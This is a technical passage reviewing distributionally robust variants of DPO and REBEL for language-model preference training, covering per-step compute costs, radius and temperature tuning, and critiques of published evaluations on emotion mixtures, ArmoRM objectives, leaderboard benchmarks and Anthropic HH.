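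| DPO, Mandal and colleagues | total variation radius 0.1 to 1.0 | group share from 20% to between 30% and 100% |
| Reward models, Mandal and colleagues | chi-squared radius 0.4 | group share from 20% to 45% |
| DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues | label radius 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1 | label probability from 80% to 76%, 73% and 67% |

The published settings are poor defaults for a new dataset. In their leaderboard experiments, Xu and colleagues report temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.005 for the 3-billion model, and 0.005 and 0.01 for the 8-billion model, but they give no rule for choosing them. For the 8-billion model, the better temperature depends on the benchmark. Sahu and Wells omit the radii and temperatures from their training details.

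### Tuning on the target distribution

To call a method robust is to claim that it performs well on a distribution the developer did not know during training. If the developer picks the radius by testing several values on that distribution, the experiment shows only that some radius would have worked. The developer could also use data from that distribution to tune plain DPO's β, learning rate and stopping point, or add it to the training set, so a fair comparison would give the baseline the same access.

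Picking the best result also exaggerates the gain. If five radii are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be 1.7 points too high. That is most of the 2.0 to 2.6 points that KL weighting added in Sahu and Wells's Anthropic HH experiment. They kept that dataset out of training to serve as an unseen target. But they evaluated the policies on a fixed part of it every 200 steps and do not say how they chose the robustness settings or the final checkpoint. If those evaluations influenced either choice, the target was no longer unseen.

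A cleaner design uses separate shifts for tuning and testing. In the emotion experiments, for example, the training labels give anger a weight of 0.1 and fear a weight of 0.9. A developer could choose the radius at an anger weight of 0.3, fix it, and then test once at weights from 0.5 to 1. Publishing the test results for every radius tried would also show whether the gain depends on a lucky choice of radius.

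## What each method costs to run

Reweighting a batch takes a few thousand operations on losses the model has already produced, so training against a KL, chi-squared or total variation ball can run at nearly the speed of plain DPO. Altering the prompts requires extra passes through the model and can multiply the compute several times. For most methods, though, repeating the training run to find a suitable radius or temperature uses the most compute.

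### The cost of a DPO step

Let F be the compute needed to run the policy forward over both responses to every prompt in the batch. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass takes about 2F, half for the gradients with respect to each layer's inputs and half for those with respect to its weights. A DPO step therefore takes 3F if the reference log-probabilities are already stored, and 4F if the reference model has to run at every step.

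For example, a model with 8 billion parameters might train on batches of 64 pairs, with 500 tokens in each prompt and response combined. Each batch then has 128 sequences and 64,000 tokens, so one forward pass (F) needs about 10¹⁵ operations. If eight H100 GPUs each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 per cent of their peak, a forward pass takes 0.32 seconds and a DPO step takes 0.96 seconds. One pass over 60,000 pairs takes 15 minutes. The times and memory figures for this example are estimates, and actual values depend on the hardware, the software and the length of the text.

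Storing the reference log-probabilities takes two numbers per pair, or 480 kilobytes for the whole dataset. Keeping the reference model loaded takes 16 GB on every GPU. Training itself needs about 30 GB per GPU under DeepSpeed ZeRO-2, the setup Xu and colleagues used for their Llama models. ZeRO-2 keeps all the parameters on each GPU (16 GB) and divides the gradients and optimiser state among the GPUs (14 GB per GPU).

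### Reweighting costs almost nothing

Sorting n losses takes on the order of n log n comparisons. For 64 losses that is about 400 comparisons, or one for every 8 trillion operations in the model's passes. A bisection with 40 rounds takes perhaps 15,000 operations. In practice the delay comes from launching hundreds of tiny jobs on the GPU, which may take a few milliseconds. This delay doesn't depend on model size, so its share of the total time shrinks as models grow.

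Gathering the losses also requires every GPU to finish its forward pass before any of them can compute the weights and start the backward pass. If one GPU has unusually long responses, the others sit idle. KL weighting at a fixed temperature avoids this wait if the code applies the normalising sum after the backward pass.

With a fixed-radius ball, gradient accumulation adds the extra forward pass described earlier, which raises the running time from 3F to 4F, or from 0.96 to 1.28 seconds.

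CVaR can offset this extra compute because pairs with zero weight need no second pass. Training on the worst fraction α of a batch takes F + 3αF, which is 2.5F for the worst half, less than plain DPO. But fewer pairs contribute to each update. Training on 64 pairs that make up the worst tenth of a batch requires scoring 640 pairs, so the step takes 13F, or 4.2 seconds.

Computing exact weights for the whole dataset is slow because it requires the loss on every pair; sorting the losses takes little time. Scoring 60,000 pairs takes five minutes, a third as long as a full training pass. A developer could do this occasionally, but doing it at every step would take too long.

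### Differentiating through an input gradient

The WDPO gradient penalty about doubles the work of a DPO step:

- The forward pass costs F.
- The gradient with respect to the prompt costs another F, since it needs no weight gradients.
- The final backward pass goes through both of these computations, at twice the cost of each, which adds 4F.

The total is 6F, or 1.92 seconds, if only the policy receives the altered prompt. If the reference receives it too, computing the penalty also requires the reference's input gradient, which adds 2F per step. That gradient never changes, because the penalty is evaluated at the original prompt, so it could be computed once per pair. But with 250 prompt tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, storing it for 60,000 pairs would take about 120 GB in 16-bit precision.

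Memory is often the tighter limit. The second differentiation needs the intermediate results of the first backward pass, which are about as large as those of the forward pass. If it also requires unfused attention, the attention weights must be stored, and their size grows with the square of the sequence length. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one 16-bit copy of these weights takes 0.5 GB for a sequence of 500 tokens and 33 GB for a sequence of 4,000.

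Memory use may help explain why Xu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model only with KLDPO, a choice they attribute to limited computing resources. Their prompts and responses could each have up to 1,024 tokens. At that length, one copy of the attention weights takes about 17 GB for a single pair. An 80 GB GPU that holds the training state and a loaded reference model has 34 GB left, so two copies would fill the remaining memory.

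The finite-difference version of the penalty avoids these memory problems but takes more computation. Finding the direction of the shift takes 2F, and training takes 3F on the original prompts and 3F on the shifted ones, for a total of 8F. The code can backpropagate through the two losses one after the other, so memory use stays close to that of DPO. If the step length h equals the radius, the loss on the original prompts cancels and the total falls to 5F, or 1.6 seconds.

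### Gradient ascent and sampling

Each step of gradient ascent on the prompt embeddings takes 2F of compute, for one forward pass and one input gradient. K ascent steps followed by a normal policy update take (3 + 2K)F in total. One ascent step raises the time per update from 0.96 to 1.6 seconds, and three raise it to 2.9 seconds.

These figures apply when the code computes only the input gradient, with `torch.autograd.grad`. Calling `backward()` instead also computes the weight gradients, which raises the compute for each ascent step to 3F. PyTorch then adds these to the gradients for the policy update unless the code clears them first.

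The reference model can add much more computation. In TPO, Jian and Yang apply the same perturbation to the prompt in both the policy and the frozen reference. The reference log-probabilities then depend on the perturbation, so they cannot be precomputed. Every ascent step uses both models, which brings the total to 4(K + 1)F, or 2.6 seconds with one ascent step and 5.1 seconds with three.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains small added matrices. This avoids computing most of the weight gradients, so the compute for a DPO step falls to about 2F, but an ascent step still takes 2F. Adding one ascent step therefore doubles the training compute with LoRA, compared with an increase of two thirds when training all the weights.

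Sinkhorn sampling with S altered copies of each pair takes 3SF, or 7.7 seconds for eight copies. A faster version scores all the copies without gradients, draws one at random with probability equal to its weight, and trains only on that copy. This takes (S + 3)F, or 3.5 seconds for eight copies. Its gradient is the same on average but noisier.

### The methods compared

The table assumes stored reference log-probabilities except where noted. The times are estimates for the 8-billion-parameter example. The communication and memory figures include only what each method needs beyond plain DPO.

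| Method | Work per step | Time (seconds) | Extra memory | Extra communication | Stored between steps | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 3F | 0.96 | – | – | reference log-probabilities | β |
| KL, fixed temperature | 3F | 0.96 | none | one sum, or all losses | nothing more | τ |
| KL or chi-squared, fixed radius | 3F; 4F with accumulation | 0.96; 1.28 | none | all losses | nothing more | ρ |
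| Total variation | 3F; 4F with accumulation | 0.96; 1.28 | none | all losses | nothing more | ρ |
| CVaR | 3F; (1 + 3α)F with a scoring pass | 0.96; 0.80 at α = 0.5 | none | all losses | nothing more | α |
| Known groups | 3F | 0.96 | none | average loss of each group | one weight per group | step size η, limit on weights |
| Label-only ball | 3F | 0.96 | none | none | soft labels | ρ |
| Gradient penalty, differentiated twice | 6F | 1.92 | about double the activations, plus attention weights | none for the squared penalty | nothing more | penalty strength |
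| Gradient penalty, finite difference | 8F | 2.56 | one shift per prompt | sum of squared gradient norms | nothing more | ρ, h |
| K ascent steps, policy only | (3 + 2K)F | 1.60 at K = 1 | one shift per prompt | none | nothing more | γ, step size, K, any length limit |
| K ascent steps, reference included | 4(K + 1)F | 2.56 at K = 1 | reference model and one shift per prompt | none | nothing more | γ, step size, K, any length limit |
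| Sinkhorn, S copies | 3SF | 7.68 at S = 8 | all copies of a pair at once | none | nothing more | temperature, noise level, S |

The communication column applies when each GPU holds all the parameters. If the parameters are divided among the GPUs, the GPUs have to collect them again for every extra pass, so ascent and sampling are slower than the table shows.

### Measured run times

Jian and Yang timed TPO on UltraFeedback with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and two H100 GPUs. Reweighting groups took about 3.5 minutes longer than DPO. Adding prompt perturbations raised the overhead to 13.8 minutes, and including label robustness raised it to 14.9 minutes.

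The prompt perturbations therefore account for 10.3 minutes. If the timed run used one ascent step, as the emotion experiments did, the cost model predicts about 12 minutes for 60,000 pairs as long as those in the example. This agreement gives the model some support, but it depends on guesses about text length and GPU speed.

The overhead for groups is about 0.2 seconds per step at 64 pairs per batch, far more than arithmetic on a handful of weights should take. Jian and Yang use CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation library, to return the group weights to their allowed set after each update, and the algorithm also draws a separate minibatch from every group. Either could explain much of the delay. Two short bisections would be enough to return the weights to the allowed set, one for the groups that gain weight and one for those that lose it.

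The 1.1 minutes for label robustness are probably noise or unrelated overhead, since the method adds only one term to each loss. This fits Kim and colleagues' claim that DPO-PRO, which also changes only the label probabilities, adds negligible computation.

Jin and colleagues' segment-weighting runs, described earlier, took about a sixth longer than training without robust weighting. Developers who see a similar overhead should profile the surrounding code first.

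### Generating responses and labels

Online training also has to generate responses. In the example, each GPU reads all 16 GB of the model's weights for every new token, which takes about 5 milliseconds. Generating 250-token responses therefore takes at least 1.2 seconds, longer than a DPO update, so computing the KL or chi-squared weights in the online method of Sahu and Wells takes a small share of the total training time. Their method also does not need the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy. A value network the same size as the policy would roughly double the memory needed for training.

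Label-only methods can move much of their computation into data collection. Querying a judge ten times about each of 60,000 pairs takes 600,000 queries. If the judge is another 8-billion-parameter model and processes 750 tokens per query, the queries take about 38 minutes on the same GPUs, compared with 15 minutes for a full pass of DPO training. Reading the judge's probabilities for the two choices takes only one query per pair, or about 4 minutes in total. The developer can reuse the labels for every radius they try.

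DPO-PRO also saves resources because small batches do not bias its objective. Kim and colleagues trained with a batch size of two on a 40 GB A100 GPU.

### Larger batches and noisier gradients

For the KL objective, halving the minibatch bias requires a batch about twice as large. A pass over the data then takes the same time but contains half as many updates. In the earlier example, the weights at τ = 1 concentrate on the equivalent of 600 pairs out of 60,000, and keeping the bias to about 0.01 takes a batch of roughly 5,000 pairs. Each step then takes 75 seconds, and a full pass contains only 12 updates. Methods that carry information between batches can reduce the batch size needed.

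Uneven weights also make the gradient noisier. Matching the noise of plain DPO takes about 1.5 times as many pairs for a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5, and 1/α times as many for CVaR, by the earlier formula for effective sample size. These factors are only a rough guide to the extra training time, because gradient noise doesn't always limit progress.

For total variation, larger batches eventually stop helping. The worst pair always has a weight of at least ρ, so the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ², which is 100 at ρ = 0.1. Increasing the batch sixteenfold, from 64 to 1,024, raises the effective size only from 37 to 90, which reduces the noise by little more than a factor of two.

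### The cost of choosing a radius

Trying five temperatures for KLDPO takes five times the compute of a single run, so the overhead of the weights is negligible by comparison. In the 8-billion-parameter example, with one pass over the data per run, the earlier 20-run search over left-out groups takes about 5 hours with KL weights and 10 hours with the gradient penalty differentiated twice.

Methods with several settings are much harder to tune. For the emotion experiments, Jian and Yang searched over two values of γ, four step sizes for the group weights, four group radii, four prompt radii and five label radii. Testing every combination would take 640 runs, which would occupy the eight GPUs in the example for about 18 days at one ascent step per update.

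Changing one setting at a time from a common starting point takes only 15 runs, or about 10 hours. In Jian and Yang's sensitivity tests, the group radius had a mild effect, and increasing the prompt radius from very small values helped at first but soon made little difference. The label radius mattered more, and large values lowered accuracy. A developer with a small budget could therefore fix the group and prompt radii at moderate values and use most of the runs to compare label radii. This may miss a good combination, and the pattern may not hold for a larger model or another dataset, because the tests used a 1-billion-parameter model on the emotion data.

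## Testing whether robust training worked

A robust method can beat DPO for reasons unrelated to robustness. It may have been tuned more, or it may have changed the model less in an experiment where preference training made the model worse. Ruling out these explanations takes a few extra training runs, and the published experiments on WDPO, KLDPO and DRO-REBEL omit some of these runs.

### What a sound test compares

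Testing robustness requires preferences that shift by a known amount. A developer can take two reward functions, label the training pairs with one mixture of them, and score the trained model under both that mixture and others. Suppose DPO scores 0.74 on the training mixture and 0.20 on a shifted one, while a robust method scores 0.70 and 0.45. The robust method scores 0.04 lower than DPO without the shift and 0.25 higher with it, as robust training should. A method that scores 0.05 higher than DPO on both mixtures is better in general, but that improvement isn't evidence of robustness.

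The comparison should include the model before preference training, because this training can lower a model's scores. If it does, a robust method may beat DPO and still be worse than no training. The plain DPO baseline should also use its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data from the training distribution.

KLDPO should also be compared with plain DPO at a larger β. Suppose that raters' log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ are L, that the data contain both labels in the matching proportions, and that the policy can fit every pair separately. DPO then settles at a margin of L, and KLDPO at a fixed temperature settles at L × τ/(1 + τ), as in the earlier example with an 80 to 20 split. Since β scales the margin, plain DPO reaches the same policy if its β is multiplied by 1 + 1/τ, which doubles β at τ = 1 and triples it at τ = 0.5. With a limited policy, or with one label per pair, the two methods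 can differ, and an experiment has to show that the difference helps.

Matching the training budgets means giving each method the same data, number of updates, number of tuning runs and learning-rate schedule. With a cosine schedule and a 10 per cent warm-up, the learning rate after two epochs is still 93 per cent of its peak in a run planned for eight epochs, but zero in a run planned for two. WDPO steps take about twice the compute of DPO steps, so a second comparison could give DPO twice as many tuning runs.

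Scores vary with the random seed and the choice of test examples. If a score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points. Five runs of each method reduce it to 0.9 points. More seeds don't reduce the error from a small test set. If two policies disagree on 10 per cent of 1,024 test pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.0 point from the choice of pairs alone.

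The results should include the score under each shift, along with the average and lowest scores. The lowest score shows how much protection the method gives, and the average shows how much overall performance it gives up.

### Mixtures of anger and fear

The emotion experiment of Xu and colleagues comes closest to this design. They trained a GPT-2 classifier to score text for sadness, joy, love, anger and fear, and used its scores as rewards. A second GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on the same dataset, completed texts from their first four tokens. The training labels came from a reward that gave anger a weight of α = 0.1 and fear a weight of 0.9, and the tests then varied α. There were two kinds of mixture:

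- convex: α × anger + (1 − α) × fear
- geometric: anger^α × fear^(1 − α).

DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the weight on anger grew. WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable over the whole range and beat DPO when the mixture shifted.

On the convex mixture, a policy's average reward is α times its average anger score plus 1 − α times its average fear score, so each curve of reward against α is a straight line. A policy that averages 0.2 for anger and 0.8 for fear falls from 0.74 at α = 0.1 to 0.20 at α = 1. One that averages 0.5 for both stays at 0.5. A flat line shows only that the policy expresses the two emotions equally. A policy that expresses neither would also produce a flat line, so the height of the line matters as much as its slope.

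The geometric mixture is a harder test because it gives a high reward only if both emotions are present. At α = 0.5, a response with an anger score of 0.9 and a fear score of 0.01 gets a reward of 0.46 under the convex mixture but 0.09 under the geometric one.

The labels in this experiment suit a method that reweights examples. At α = 0.1, a purely fearful response has a reward of 0.9 and a purely angry one has a reward of 0.1, so the Bradley-Terry model prefers the fearful response 69 per cent of the time. At α = 0.9 it does so 31 per cent of the time. The training data already contain many labels in favour of anger, and raising their weight can reproduce the shifted preferences. If all the pairs were like this one, the KL radius would have to be 0.30 to cover the change.

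However, a ball of radius 0.08 is already large enough to contain an even split of the labels, and the reference policy is the best choice for any ball that contains one. Ideal robust training against the full shift would therefore leave the model unchanged. The published comparison covers only DPO, WDPO and KLDPO. Adding the starting model would show how much of the stability comes from learning less about fear, and adding DPO at β = 0.2 and 0.3 would test whether KLDPO at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 does more than a stronger penalty would.

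Sahu and Wells repeated the experiment with online versions of seven methods. DPO and REBEL again scored well at α = 0.1 and got steadily worse as α moved away from that value. WDPO and KLDPO improved modestly on DPO, the robust versions of REBEL improved more, and chi-squared REBEL was the most stable. These results give some outside support for WDPO and KLDPO, although the group that ran the test has a competing method.

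The two sets of curves aren't directly comparable. Sahu and Wells say in the main text that their reward model scores each emotion separately, but in the appendix they describe a classifier that assigns each text to one of six emotions. If the rewards are that classifier's probabilities, the rewards for anger and fear can't add up to more than 1, and a policy that treats them equally can score at most 0.5 on any convex mixture. In the original experiment, both scores can approach 1. The average reward also comes from only 64 prompts. With one response per prompt and a standard deviation of 0.4 between responses, its standard error would be 0.05.

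### Objectives left out of the training labels

The reward model ArmoRM scores each response on 19 objectives and combines them into an overall score. Xu and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model for four epochs on labels from an equal mixture of two objectives. They measured helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and the overall score. With each of the three pairs of objectives used for training, WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures.

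They state that three of the five measures were unseen in training, but the number depends on the training pair:

- Truthfulness and complexity include none of the five, so all five were unseen.
- Coherence and a second helpfulness score, from a different set of ratings, include one, so four were unseen.
- Correctness and helpfulness include two, so three were unseen.

Switching to an unseen objective from the same reward model is a mild shift. The overall score is partly made up of the training objectives, and responses that ArmoRM scores highly for correctness are likely to score well for honesty too. A flaw in ArmoRM could raise several scores at once. WDPO and KLDPO also did better on the objectives used to create the labels, so part of their advantage is a general improvement.

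In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues trained on equal mixtures of two objectives and varied the weights at test time from one objective alone to the other alone. They found that both robust methods beat DPO on honesty and complexity when the weights moved in either direction. For helpfulness and coherence, WDPO was particularly stable at both penalty strengths. These mixtures are convex, so the seven test points on each line again depend on only two independent numbers, the policy's average scores on the two objectives, and the worst case is the lower of the two.

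Sahu and Wells ran a similar test on 128 prompts, with honesty, coherence and the overall score as the unseen measures. DPO and REBEL dropped noticeably on these measures, WDPO and KLDPO recovered some of the loss, and the robust versions of REBEL did even better. The size of the shift is unclear because the paper describes the training objectives as equally weighted but also gives a mixing weight of 0.1.

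### The leaderboard benchmarks

For their largest experiment, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and paired the response that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public set of benchmarks. IFEval measures instruction following, MATH uses hard competition problems, and MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about long stories. BBH covers mixed reasoning, GPQA graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro general knowledge. All scores are percentages.

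| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO stopped early | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 1B, WDPO, penalty 0.01 | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| 3B, WDPO, penalty 0.005 | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
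| 8B, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 72 | 51 | 24 | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO with τ = 0.01 raises IFEval by 13 points and MATH by 19, but lowers MuSR by 8. The table has no error bars. Like the benchmark tests of TPO, the experiment measures how well the model retains its general abilities after training on ArmoRM's preferences. It doesn't define a shift in preferences.

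Xu and colleagues also list 39 subtests and say their methods do better on most. At 1 billion parameters, KLDPO at τ = 0.05 beats early-stopped DPO on 22, loses on 14 and ties on 3. If each untied result were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. At 8 billion parameters, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 wins 22, including all seven maths subtests, loses 13 and ties 4.

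The large gains are all on IFEval and MATH, the two benchmarks that require the model to write an answer. The others are multiple-choice, and KLDPO never gains more than 4 points on any of them. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, lists exact match as the measure for MATH, so a model that solves a problem but presents the answer in an unexpected form can score zero. This may explain why the 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 3 per cent on MATH, below the 1-billion-parameter model's 8 per cent. A general loss of ability is less likely, because its BBH and MMLU-Pro scores are much higher than the smaller model's. Reading twenty of its MATH answers would probably show whether the answer format was the cause.

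### Better than DPO or less damaged

The leaderboard table has no row for the models before preference training, but other sources give approximate scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | After DPO | After KLDPO, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.4 | 62 | 75 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 23 | 3 | 22 |

The IFEval score comes from *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, a page in Accenture's model catalogue. The MATH score comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. Epoch AI lists the model only as Llama 3.1-8B, but a score of 82 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fits the instruct version. Both sources may have used different prompts and scoring rules from Xu and colleagues, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between DPO and the starting model is about 20 points on each benchmark.

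DPO severely damaged the model's instruction following and mathematics. KLDPO avoided most of the damage but, on this evidence, didn't improve either skill. More training made the DPO model worse. Its IFEval score fell from 62 per cent after two epochs to 53 per cent after four.

KLDPO still showed damage on the MuSR benchmark. According to Hugging Face, MuSR's three parts offer two, five and three choices per question, so random guessing would average about 34 per cent. KLDPO scores 34 and 36 per cent at its two temperatures, and DPO scores 44. On the part about allocating people to teams, guessing gives 33 per cent, and KLDPO scores 24 and 28. The KLDPO models had therefore lost most or all of the ability that the DPO model still showed on MuSR.

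KLDPO may have preserved the other abilities simply by moving the model less. At temperatures of 0.005 and 0.01, a few pairs can dominate each batch, and the updates from different batches may partly cancel. In the idealised case above, τ = 0.01 would have the same effect as raising β from 0.01 to 1.01, which would hold the policy very close to the reference. That calculation doesn't strictly apply here, because the higher-scoring response is always labelled as preferred, but it still suggests a check that needs little compute. The check is to train plain DPO at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and at a lower learning rate, and compare the models at the same KL divergence from the reference.

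Another reason for that check is that the DPO baseline is weak. It scored 62 per cent on IFEval, while the DPO baseline in Jian and Yang's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.4 per cent, about the same as KLDPO here. Their training data and test settings may differ, but a result that depends on the lower score needs a second DPO run to confirm it.

### What counts as a win on Anthropic HH

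Of the experiments covered here, Sahu and Wells's on Anthropic HH comes closest to a test on a separate dataset. KL weighting added 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points to the win rates of DPO and REBEL. The Wasserstein versions gained less. WDPO won on 73.5 per cent of pairs with the 1-billion-parameter model and 74.2 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model, 1.4 and 1.3 points more than DPO. Wasserstein REBEL won on 76.1 and 76.9 per cent, 2.3 and 1.9 points more than REBEL.

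A win here means only that the DPO margin is positive. The policy generates no answer for a judge to prefer. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response is −82 under the reference and −80 under the policy, and that of the rejected response is −61 and −60. The log-ratio difference is 2 − 1 = 1, so the pair counts as a win, even though the policy still assigns the rejected response e²⁰ times the probability of the preferred one.

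This measure can't show whether training improved the model. The starting model has a margin of zero on every pair, so it neither wins nor loses. A model could also raise its win rate while its own answers get worse, because the test uses only responses already in the dataset. Having the trained and starting models answer the same prompts, then comparing their answers, would test what users receive.

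The test set has at most 1,024 pairs, so at a win rate of 78 per cent, the choice of pairs alone gives a standard error of at least 1.3 points. Sahu and Wells report an uncertainty of 1.08 for the method with that win rate. They don't define it, but it is too small to include the error from the choice of test pairs. All the methods were tested on the same pairs, so the differences between methods may be more precise than the individual win rates. A bootstrap that resamples the test pairs and recomputes each difference would measure that precision.

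According to the caption of the paper's results table, all REBEL variants beat all DPO variants, but plain REBEL's win rates are slightly below KLDPO's for both models. The main text also states that the policies never trained on Anthropic HH, but the appendix on that experiment describes holding out a small test set and training on the rest. This description may refer to the HelpSteer2 pairs, since the appendix also states that training used other sources. If the policies did train on Anthropic HH, the experiment would not measure performance on an unseen dataset, so the released code is worth checking before relying on the result.

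### From symptom to cause

Four problems are common enough to look for in any robust training run.

| Symptom | Possible cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| One pair takes most of the weight | temperature too low for the spread of the losses | compare τ with the losses' standard deviation |
| One pair takes most of the weight | wrong label | have someone relabel the pair |
| One pair takes most of the weight | unusually long responses | plot loss against length |
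| Loss rises on ordinary held-out prompts | memorised training labels | see whether plain DPO does the same |
| Loss rises on ordinary held-out prompts | ambiguity set too large | repeat with half the radius |
| Loss rises on ordinary held-out prompts | gradient flows through the weights | run the four-loss gradient test |
| Results match plain DPO | nearly equal weights | log the divergence of the weights |
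| Results match plain DPO | one pair per device | count the pairs in each normalising sum |
| Results match plain DPO | hard labels in a label-only ball | look for probabilities other than 0 and 1 |
| Gain disappears under another judge | first judge also labelled the training pairs | use a judge from another model family |
| Gain disappears under another judge | longer answers | compare answers of similar length |

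A long response can make one pair dominate even when its label is correct, because the DPO margin sums over tokens and small changes add up. If the policy moves in the wrong direction by 0.02 per token, the log-ratio difference is −1 for a 50-token response and −20 for a 1,000-token one. At β = 0.1 the losses are 0.74 and 2.13, and KLDPO at τ = 0.5 gives the longer pair 16 times the weight of the shorter one. Raising τ reduces the effect. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length removes most of it, but changes the DPO objective and requires a new β. A low effective sample size can trigger an automatic warning.

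When the loss on ordinary prompts rises, the training losses of the easiest pairs help identify the cause. If those losses keep falling, the model is probably memorising labels, and stopping earlier should help. If they rise from the first few updates, the gradient may be wrong. A large ambiguity set makes them rise slowly while the hardest pairs improve, and the developer has to decide whether the added robustness is worth the higher loss. It is normal for the loss on ordinary prompts to be slightly higher than with plain DPO, because plain DPO minimises exactly that loss.

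Two short runs can show whether the robust part of the code works at all. With a radius of zero, or with the weights forced to be equal, a run with the same seed should reproduce plain DPO's loss curve almost exactly. At an extreme setting, such as a KL temperature of 0.001, the curve should diverge from DPO's within a few steps after the losses begin to differ from one another. If both runs match DPO, the weights are not affecting the gradient. If neither run matches, something other than the weights has changed, often the scale of the loss or the order of the data.

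If a gain disappears under a new judge, it may not have been a real improvement for users. In the multi-objective experiments, ArmoRM both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so a policy that exploited its flaws would look better in every plot. In DPO-PRO's results, a reward model and GPT-4o-mini ranked the methods differently. The second judge should see the answers in both orders, because many language-model judges favour one position. If the judges still disagree, people can compare about 200 pairs of answers. At a true win rate of 60 per cent, the standard error would be 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish that rate from an even split.
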